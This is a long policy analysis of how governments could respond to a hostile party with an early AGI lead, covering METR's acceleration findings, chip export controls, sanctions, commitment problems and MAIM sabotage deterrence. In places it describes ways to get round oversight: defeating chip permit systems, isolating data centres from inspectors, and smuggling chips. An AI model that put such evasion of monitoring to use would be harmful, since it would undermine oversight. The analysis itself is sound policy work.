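The US nuclear monopoly is one fairly close historical test of how much the sole holder of a powerful technology can extract from its rivals. It lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

Japan surrendered within days of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it. After that, the United States gained surprisingly little from the bomb. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would make the Soviet government easier to deal with at a conference in London in September 1945, but the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made no concessions. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Stalin did withdraw his troops from northern Iran that year, and President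 Truman later claimed that an ultimatum had forced him to, but historians have found no record of one.

Communists backed by Moscow took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June, Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, though these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. Aircraft supplied the city with coal and food until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not stop him from starting the blockade, though it may have made him more cautious about attacking the supply aircraft.

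The bomb achieved so little partly because the United States had few of them, about nine in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and each one took a team days to assemble. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. Truman did not want another war, and he rejected the idea of bombing the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb.

The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. In July 1949, the month before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Spies inside the American project had passed its designs to Moscow, and the first Soviet device closely copied the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

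An early lead in AGI could give more power than the early American lead in atomic bombs did. An AGI can help build its successor, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once, whereas atomic bombs could not design better bombs and plutonium took years to produce. Truman could use his weapons only by starting a nuclear war, but a hostile party with AGI can use it every day to steal secrets, make money and break into networks, often without anyone being able to prove it. That party may also be much more willing to threaten people than Truman was.

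On the other hand, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons during the American monopoly, while several of the states likely to respond to a hostile AGI do. The monopoly is therefore good evidence that a rival can refuse to obey a state with a terrifying new weapon, but weaker evidence of what a ruthless holder of a system that keeps improving could get from a country that can't retaliate.

### How fast the gap might grow

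There is now some evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development. The evaluator METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewing internal records and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on tasks with clear goals and checkable answers about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

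The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

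METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally, and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double: 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3. Finding better methods in turn takes labour and experiments. In a simple formula that gives them equal importance,

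rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

so tripling the rate without extra compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of about four to nine. She then raises the estimate to around ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic staff informally put the help they get from AI at about twelvefold.

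By the same reasoning, the acceleration could end, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. If that help grows quickly enough, progress will speed up again. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders can't tell which is more likely because the published report omits the evidence they would need. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying this was to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of how fast methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration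 over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check this finding.

Anthropic's public statements had been less worrying. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

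METR's result also compares one company with its own past. A lead grows only when the leader moves faster than its followers, so if every leading laboratory has doubled its pace, the company in front hasn't gained any ground.

### A simple model of the lead

If the holder's pace and the followers' pace both stay constant, then

lead after *t* months = starting lead + (*s* − 1) × *t*

where *s* is the holder's pace divided by the followers'. Take a six-month lead and a holder that moves twice as fast. In a year the holder makes 24 months of progress at the ordinary pace and the followers make 12, so the lead grows from six months to 18.

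Now suppose the followers obtain a copy of the holder's system every three months, by theft or otherwise, and that each copy is three months old when they get it running. The holder makes six months of progress in those three months, so the followers are six months behind when each copy starts running. If the copy lets them do research at the holder's pace, the gap stays at six months. If they continue at the ordinary pace, it widens to nine months before the next copy brings it back to six.

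The result depends heavily on the pace, as the table shows for METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The calculation assumes that the followers haven't sped up at all.

| Holder's pace relative to followers | Lead after a year without copying | Lead with a three-month-old copy every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 9.6 months | 3.9 to 4.8 months |
| 2 times | 18 months | 6 to 9 months |
| 3 times | 30 months | 9 to 15 months |

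Copying stops the lead from growing without limit, but the age of the copies matters as much as how often they arrive. If the followers could run the holder's newest system on the day it was finished, a holder moving twice as fast would never be more than three months ahead. If copies took six months to arrive, the followers would be at least a year behind.

So far, followers have stayed fairly close. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. That comparison leaves out unreleased models and differences in the number of chips.

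The model measures progress in AI rather than power. An 18-month lead can be a large advantage in hacking, where an attacker can use a newly found flaw the same day. It is less of an advantage in detecting submarines, which requires manufacturing sensors and putting them in the sea. If that takes three years, rivals have a chance to notice and catch up in AI before the sensor network is finished.

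### Signs that a lead is decisive, useful or fleeting

The signs below are judgements based on these arguments. A decisive lead should produce signs in several rows at once, because research, industry and military forces would all have to change.

| What to watch | Fleeting lead | Useful lead | Possibly decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in ability, including unreleased systems | Shrinks from one comparison to the next | Holds steady | Grows over several comparisons in a row |
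| Copying and independent discovery | Rivals match each advance within weeks | Rivals match it after some months | Copies are badly out of date, or rivals lack the chips to run them |
| Industry | Impressive tests, few new products | Higher profits and better conventional weapons | New sensors, interceptors or drones in mass production |
| Rivals' nuclear forces | No unusual activity | Attempts to enter command networks | Hidden submarines and launchers repeatedly found, or command links failing without explanation |
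| Behaviour towards nuclear-armed states | Bargains as before | Puts pressure on their partners but avoids direct conflict | Threatens their vital interests and no longer seems to fear retaliation |

A single impressive model doesn't show that a lead is growing. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that the jump in capability might partly reflect an unusually large training run, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. Responders need to see at least two or three successive systems to tell a one-off jump from a trend, and if they see only the ones the holder releases, they may notice the trend late. Threatening behaviour is also ambiguous, because a leader may be bluffing or believe exaggerated reports from his own laboratory.

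In the scenario, the rival has a five-month lead and is searching power grids for flaws. The agency has reported no new weapons factories and no sign that the rival can find submarines. If the responders have nuclear weapons, the lead looks useful to the rival and dangerous to anyone with a badly protected grid, but not yet decisive. A neighbour without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally could reasonably be more alarmed. Both should try to find out when the rival's successor system will be finished and how good it will be. If it arrives in two months and improves on the current system by as much as a year of ordinary progress would, the rival's lead is growing.

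## Using trade, chip supply and negotiation as pressure

The rival's successor system could be two months away, so trade pressure has to work very quickly or aim at later developments. Responders can try to change the minds of the rival's leaders by imposing economic losses, which works only if those leaders mind the losses. They can also withhold chips and services to limit what the leaders are able to do, whatever they decide, but this works only if suppliers respect the ban. At best, these measures affect how the rival uses the AGI it already has and how soon it gets a better one.

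### Penalties from mildest to harshest

Miles Brundage, writing in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, proposes graduated incentives. Countries and companies would get the newest chips, chip design tools and large-scale cloud computing only if they met agreed safety and security standards and let auditors check their compliance. A party that broke the rules or left the audit system could lose its chip imports, or the supplier could switch off its chips remotely. Governments could add tariffs, limits on international payments, visa bans and a full embargo. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten force. Brundage would also reward parties that comply, for example with early access to commercial AI products.

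Brundage argues that enforcement is more credible when governments have a range of responses and clearly specify what triggers each one. A holder that suffers every penalty at once has little left to lose by behaving worse. In the scenario, ministers could tell the rival privately that its largest banks would lose access to foreign payments if it planted malicious code in the power grid, and would regain access if it removed the code.

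The scheme assumes the parties have already agreed on standards. A hostile holder may not have agreed to any, so responders would have to choose the triggers themselves and persuade other countries that those triggers were fair. The table lists the main measures, with rough estimates of how fast they work.

| Measure | Who must cooperate | How soon it hurts | Which holders it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
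| Public attribution | Agencies willing to reveal some of their evidence | The same day | Companies and factions that depend on secrecy; states and criminals much less |
| Targeted sanctions | Countries where the targets keep money, travel or sell goods | Days for frozen accounts, months for lost sales | Companies, executives and officials with property abroad |
| Financial exclusion | Governments that issue the main currencies, large banks and payment networks | Days to weeks | States and companies that trade abroad; some criminals |
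| Chip export ban | Countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, and those that resell them | Many months | States and companies that need more chips |
| Cutting off cloud services | Cloud companies and the countries that host their data centres | Hours, once the provider has identified the customer | Criminal groups, and anyone else who rents computing abroad |
| Remote deactivation | Chip designers, before they sell the chips | Minutes, if the mechanism works | Anyone who owns such chips and can't disable the mechanism |
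| Full embargo | Nearly all the holder's trading partners | Months to years | States, including people who have no say in what the holder does |

Public attribution is the mildest measure, but it could ruin a company that has hidden AGI from its own regulator. It also makes harsher measures easier to organize, because other governments will want to see evidence before they give up trade. However, it shows the holder what the responders' spies can see.

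Financial exclusion can do damage quickly without changing a government's policy. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. They soon barred several large Russian banks from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The rouble fell sharply but recovered within months, and Russia continued the war.

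Responders can't add a remote off switch to chips they have already sold, and Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips contained no kill switches. Future chips could stop working unless they received a new digital permit every few weeks, so the owner couldn't escape control just by disconnecting them from the internet. But a hostile party with AGI and physical possession of the chips could set thousands of copies of the AGI to work on defeating the permit system. Anyone who stole the codes might also be able to turn off the responders' own data centres. Brundage accepts that such mechanisms need careful design to keep their effects on privacy and security acceptable.

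### How often sanctions change a policy

In the best-known estimate of how often economic sanctions work, published in 2007, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg judged 34% of 204 episodes since the First World War at least partly successful. Robert Pape, a political scientist, had argued in 1997 that the true figure was under 5%.

They disagree mainly about what counts as success. Hufbauer's team gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning countries wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. The team multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case with two scores of 3 therefore counts as a success, even if the target made only part of the change and other pressures helped.

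Pape required evidence that the target had conceded a significant part of what the other side demanded, and that nothing else explained the concession better. He reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the study had found among 115 cases and kept five, or about 4% of all 115. He concluded that force had decided 18 of the others, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were unclear.

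The higher figure deserves more weight if ministers plan to combine sanctions with other pressure, while Pape's is the better guide if they hope that sanctions alone will make a rival government back down. Both figures may understate the power of threats because, as the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2003, targets that are willing to give way often do so before anyone imposes sanctions, which leaves the stubborn cases in the record.

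Sanctions also tend to work better when they demand less. Hufbauer's team found that they succeeded in about half of the cases where the goal was a modest policy change, and in about 30% of those where it was a major one. The team also found that sanctions worked better against friendly countries than against hostile ones. Giving up AGI would be an enormous concession for a hostile state. Sanctions have a better chance of winning smaller concessions, such as an agreement to stop probing hospital networks or to install a hotline.

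Even successful sanctions can be too slow. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks. Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme in November 2013 and a fuller agreement in July 2015. The rival in the scenario might train several new systems in that time. None of the cases in these studies involved a target that could use AGI to find substitute suppliers and set up front companies.

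### What a complete chip cut-off would do

Denial doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind, so a low success rate for sanctions isn't a reason to dismiss it. Its effect builds up because everyone else keeps buying chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose the world's total capacity grows at the same rate, and that a holder with 20% of it can't get another chip. Then

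share after *n* years = 20% × (*g* ÷ 2.5)^*n*

where *g* is the factor by which the holder's own capacity grows each year. With a complete cut-off, *g* is 1, so the share falls to 8% after one year and about 3% after two. Smuggled or home-made chips raise *g*, and the decline becomes much slower.

| Growth of the holder's own capacity | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|
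| None (complete cut-off) | 8% | 3.2% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 12% | 7.2% |
| 2-fold a year | 16% | 12.8% |

The holder can keep using its existing chips as its share falls. If 100,000 chips can search foreign power grids for flaws today, those still working in two years can each do as much searching as before. Better software might let them do more. If an improvement halves the computing that each copy of the AGI needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies.

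The holder's next system is more vulnerable to a chip cutoff. Developers have usually trained each generation with much more compute than the last, and rivals with growing supplies can keep doing so. A holder with a fixed supply of chips has to divide it between running its AGI, doing research and training a successor, so using the AGI for more hacking delays the successor.

A state can postpone this problem by taking chips from other users. The laboratory in the scenario has about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch counted worldwide. If companies in the same country own another million, the government could give the laboratory about ten times as many chips as it has now without importing any. The country's citizens would lose their chatbots, but an authoritarian government might accept that.

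The cut-off would also come too late to affect a successor due in two months. A holder that began with 20% of world capacity would still have about 17% by then, and would probably already have the chips it needed for the training run. Responders who expect a long contest have more to gain from a ban, provided that their growing share of the world's chips is used for defence and research.

### American chip controls and the ways round them

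The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its policy has not been steady. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from an older generation called Hopper. Officials began judging applications individually in January 2026. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive then announced that the company had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

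The officials who enforce export controls have sometimes rushed to approve sales. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls. Three people with knowledge of the matter said he had pressed staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

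Smugglers have also supplied chips that the government never approved. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules. He told senators that the company can't control how its chips move through the supply chain.

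Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, but Nvidia did not put it on a "no-sell" list until June 2025. Huang testified that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary may have held back restrictions on the company to avoid upsetting relations with China. If responders need years to act on one suspicious reseller, they can't assume that a ban will keep *g* at 1.

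A customer can also avoid smuggling by renting chips in a third country. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

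"Significant" means more than 12 million units of what the rule calls total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each. The rule would catch an attempt to rent a large training cluster, but a criminal group needs only a single server to run a stolen model. To stop such a group, cloud companies would have to check their small customers' identities and watch for suspicious use.

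Congress is trying to make the controls stricter and harder for a president to relax. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defence bill published on 8 December would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require businesses to track them, and press allies to stop selling more kinds of chipmaking equipment to China. A former White House official told them that the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so these measures have a good chance of becoming law.

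One way to track a chip is to send it a signal from a server in a known place and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, who co-sponsored the proposal, says Nvidia never put this in writing.

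The details of the Chip Security Act could still weaken tracking. The version that a House committee passed in March would let officials choose "periodic" inspections instead of signals, and would give them up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who can predict an inspection can move illegal chips out beforehand. Tracking also does little about chips that a hostile holder already has. Responders learn that some are missing, but they still have to find them.

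### What responders can offer, and what a promise is worth

Responders will usually achieve more if they offer something as well as threatening to take something away. They can offer a state an end to sanctions, a supply of chips or a promise not to attack. A company may want an operating licence or government contracts, and its engineers may want protection from prosecution if they cooperate. The members of a faction may settle for a safe way out. A terrorist group probably wants nothing that responders would give, though some of its members may trade information for shorter sentences.

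Access to rented computing is a better reward than a shipment of chips. If the holder breaks the agreement, the responders can close its account the same day, but they can't recall chips that have crossed the border. They can also extend access a little at a time, for example by a month for each month in which inspectors find no attacks on foreign networks.

The holder can easily promise restraint under pressure, but it may have much less reason to keep the promise once a successor to its AGI makes it stronger. Fearon described this commitment problem in a 1995 article on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would.

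Suppose the two sides are disputing something worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 in an open confrontation. The responders have a 60% chance of winning today, so they can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a confrontation. Once the successor is running, their chance will fall to 20%. The holder could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a confrontation, so it would break any agreement that gave it less. That leaves at most 30 for the responders, which is less than the 50 they can expect from acting now.

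A lasting agreement that gave the responders 60 and the holder 40 would suit both of them better, because the holder expects only 40 − 10 = 30 from a confrontation today. But the holder can't make the responders believe that it will still accept 40 when it could get 70. In this simple model, the weakening side prefers to act early whenever

value of the stake × fall in its chance of winning > both sides' costs of confrontation

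Here the left side is 100 × 0.4 = 40, and the combined costs are 20. If the successor would lower the responders' chance only to 50%, the left side would be 10, and they could wait. The holder can also avoid the problem by giving up something now that it can't take back later. In the example, that concession would have to be worth more than 20 to the responders.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this reasoning to AI and ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify a "power shift" problem, which is that a government's conduct under today's constraints reveals little about what it would do with far more power. They also identify a "type shift" problem, which is that new leaders may replace the ones who made the promise, or the same leaders may become more aggressive as domination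 comes within reach.

A government can try to tie its own hands by arranging to suffer consequences if it breaks its word. The usual method is a public promise, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. An aggressive leader might also accept any ordinary loss of reputation to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest therefore consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it very difficult or impossible for a country to threaten its rivals' survival even if it later wanted to.

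Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassurance when a rival doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or expects to catch up within a few years. The rival then needs only enough reassurance to make war seem not worth the risk, and only until it has caught up. This fits the scenario, where the holder's lead does not yet look decisive. Patell and Guest also note that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more believable, so in this respect a hostile holder would have a harder task than the United States. The responders would have good reason to ask it for physical limits, such as moving a large part of its chips to a neutral country under joint guard.

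The holder also has to worry that the responders will break their promises. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow its leader. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and the United States left the agreement in 2018. A government that remembers either case will want some of its reward before it gives up its chips.

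### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy ran into the same difficulty. Bernard Baruch presented it to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect all countries. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the control system was working.

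Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss controls in detail. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further in the Security Council.

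A different order of steps might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already started a crash programme to build a bomb and was very unlikely to let foreigners inspect his country. Still, the plan is a warning to anyone negotiating with a party that already has AGI. Like the Americans, the holder would want everyone else inspected before it gave anything up. The responders would be five months from having AGI themselves and, like the Soviets, would be asked to stop. They would probably refuse unless both sides could move in small steps at the same time.

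### A draft treaty for stopping superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a detailed modern version of such a bargain. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips' worth of computing power (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site.

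An H100 working at half its top speed does about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold. A laboratory with 100,000 would pass it in about three hours. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on large sites, as long as developers don't learn to train dangerous systems with far less computing. The draft would also restrict some AI research to slow such improvements. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce those limits.

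Countries that joined the draft agreement would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their AI projects. The agreement needs to apply worldwide because a pause by one country doesn't last. Its drafters estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The drafters acknowledge that governments don't currently have the political will for this.

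A ban on further training is mainly meant to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. Once a hostile party has one, a ban would preserve its lead, because it could keep running its existing system while responders five months behind would have to stop before reaching the same level. The responders would need something extra in return, such as supervised access to the hostile party's model or strict limits on how many copies it could run. Both sides might still want a ban if they feared losing control of the next system more than they feared each other.

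### How pressure can backfire

A large trading state can retaliate against trade pressure, as China did in April 2025 when it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements. Manufacturers use these elements in powerful magnets, and shortages soon interrupted some car production abroad. An AGI holder could also retaliate with untraceable hacking. Responders should therefore secure their own supplies and networks before imposing a ban, although stockpiling may warn the holder that one is coming.

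Pressure also gives the holder a reason to protect itself. If it expects a chip ban, it can buy extra chips first. If it expects deactivation, it can isolate its data centres from outside networks, and it may move them to places that satellites and inspectors can't easily see. These steps make the system harder to monitor later, even if both sides want monitoring as part of an agreement.

A ban also gives the holder's own chipmakers a guaranteed market. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Chinese-made chips already dominated the country's market when Beijing let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had to keep most of the chips it was allowed to buy outside mainland China. Export controls were only one cause of the domestic chips' dominance, because Beijing was also limiting imports and wanted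 independence from foreign suppliers. Once a country can make enough good chips at home, responders lose most of this leverage. Brundage adds that depending less on foreign suppliers may also give a country less reason to negotiate. Restricting chipmaking equipment delays self-sufficiency, so in a contest that lasts for years it matters more than a ban on finished chips alone.

The most dangerous reaction would be for the holder to use the system before its advantage faded. A holder that expects its share of world computing to fall from 20% to 3% in two years has a reason to act this year. The commitment problem is then reversed, because the holder is losing power and can't trust its opponents to be generous later. Japan faced a similar choice in July 1941, when the United States froze its assets and effectively cut off most of its oil. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders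 decided to fight while they still had fuel, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

Responders can lower this risk by making sure the holder would be better off not fighting. They could allow it a limited supply of rented computing under inspection, tell it exactly which actions would end the sanctions, and restore some trade as soon as it took the first step. However, the holder would then get its next system sooner than under a complete cut-off. In the scenario, responders could sensibly begin by asking the rival to stop searching foreign power grids and to let inspectors watch the training of its next AGI system. In return, they would offer continued access to chips and promise not to attack the data centres.

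## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival

If the rival's leaders refuse to let inspectors watch the training of their next system, ministers could also threaten to sabotage the project if it goes ahead without inspection. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known attempt to build a doctrine out of such threats. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set it out in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

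### The premise and the trigger

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state trying to build superintelligence before anyone else gives its rivals reason to disable the project. If it loses control of the system, every country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. A state that expects sabotage should therefore conclude that a bid for dominance isn't worth starting. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, and that governments only have to recognise it.

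*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, considers how the United States might respond if Beijing took the lead and came close to building AI that improves itself. The ministers in the scenario are in almost the same position.

The trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which by a crude count equals a million researchers. Even if research overall went only ten times as fast as before, it would fit a decade of progress into a year. People using AI tools to speed up their own research don't count, so the acceleration METR found at Anthropic falls short of the trigger.

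### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from mildest to most serious, so a state can show growing alarm without starting with a missile strike. The first two columns below follow the ladder Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The last column is a judgement about what each step could still do after a hostile party has AGI.

| Step | What the saboteur does | What it can achieve once the holder has AGI |
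|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on the developer's staff, messages and buildings | Shows how soon a successor will be ready |
| Covert sabotage | Steals the weights, or secretly makes training and chips perform worse | Delays the successor; a stolen copy narrows the lead |
| Overt sabotage | Openly disrupts data centres or their power supply with cyberattacks | Interrupts the AGI's work until the owner repairs the damage |
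| Armed attack | Destroys data centres or power plants | Reduces how many copies the holder can run, perhaps for a long time |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens targets unrelated to AI | Punishes the holder, at the risk of general war |

The authors think armed attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to develop better cyberattacks so that nobody needs missiles. But they still rely on the threat of missiles, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic ones. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A foreign agency could still bribe or blackmail its staff, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

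### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Several supporting measures are meant to stop a limited act of sabotage from growing into a war. Each government would explain its escalation ladder to the others, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on one laboratory for the start of a general offensive. States would build large data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos, and would agree not to fortify the data centres. The model for this agreement is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

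Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a facility running ordinary chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether it complied, which would protect the owner's secrets better than a human inspector could. States might eventually install jointly controlled off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to buy time for better verification and don't expect it to last for decades.

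The plan calls for laboratories to guard their weights against terrorists while remaining open to sabotage by rival states, and these aims are in tension. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, the one meant to keep out the best-resourced states. In principle a laboratory could stop criminals without stopping foreign intelligence services, but the gap between their abilities is narrowing as open-weight models get better at hacking.

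### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, whereas nuclear deterrence works mainly by threatening punishment after an attack. The saboteur breaks the project before its owner can use it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which replies to critics and appeared in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

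The difference matters most for timing. A country with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines can wait during a crisis, because it can still retaliate after being hit. Under MAIM, waiting is dangerous for the side making the threat, because sabotage can no longer take the capability away once the rival has finished a model and copied it. A government unsure how close its rival is to that point therefore has a reason to act early, on weaker evidence.

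### Can rivals see the danger in time?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, warned soon after the doctrine appeared that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold made the related point that a sudden jump in capability could catch other countries off guard. David Abecassis discusses the problem in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which refers to a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky to enforce a moratorium on frontier AI by bombing data centres that broke it. Such schemes work only if others can monitor AI progress and stop it while that still helps. Abecassis doubts there would be time, because automated research might take only days or weeks.

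Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their doctrine. They add that most projections put months or years between full automation and superintelligence, and that inspections would let states set earlier red lines, leaving more margin for error.

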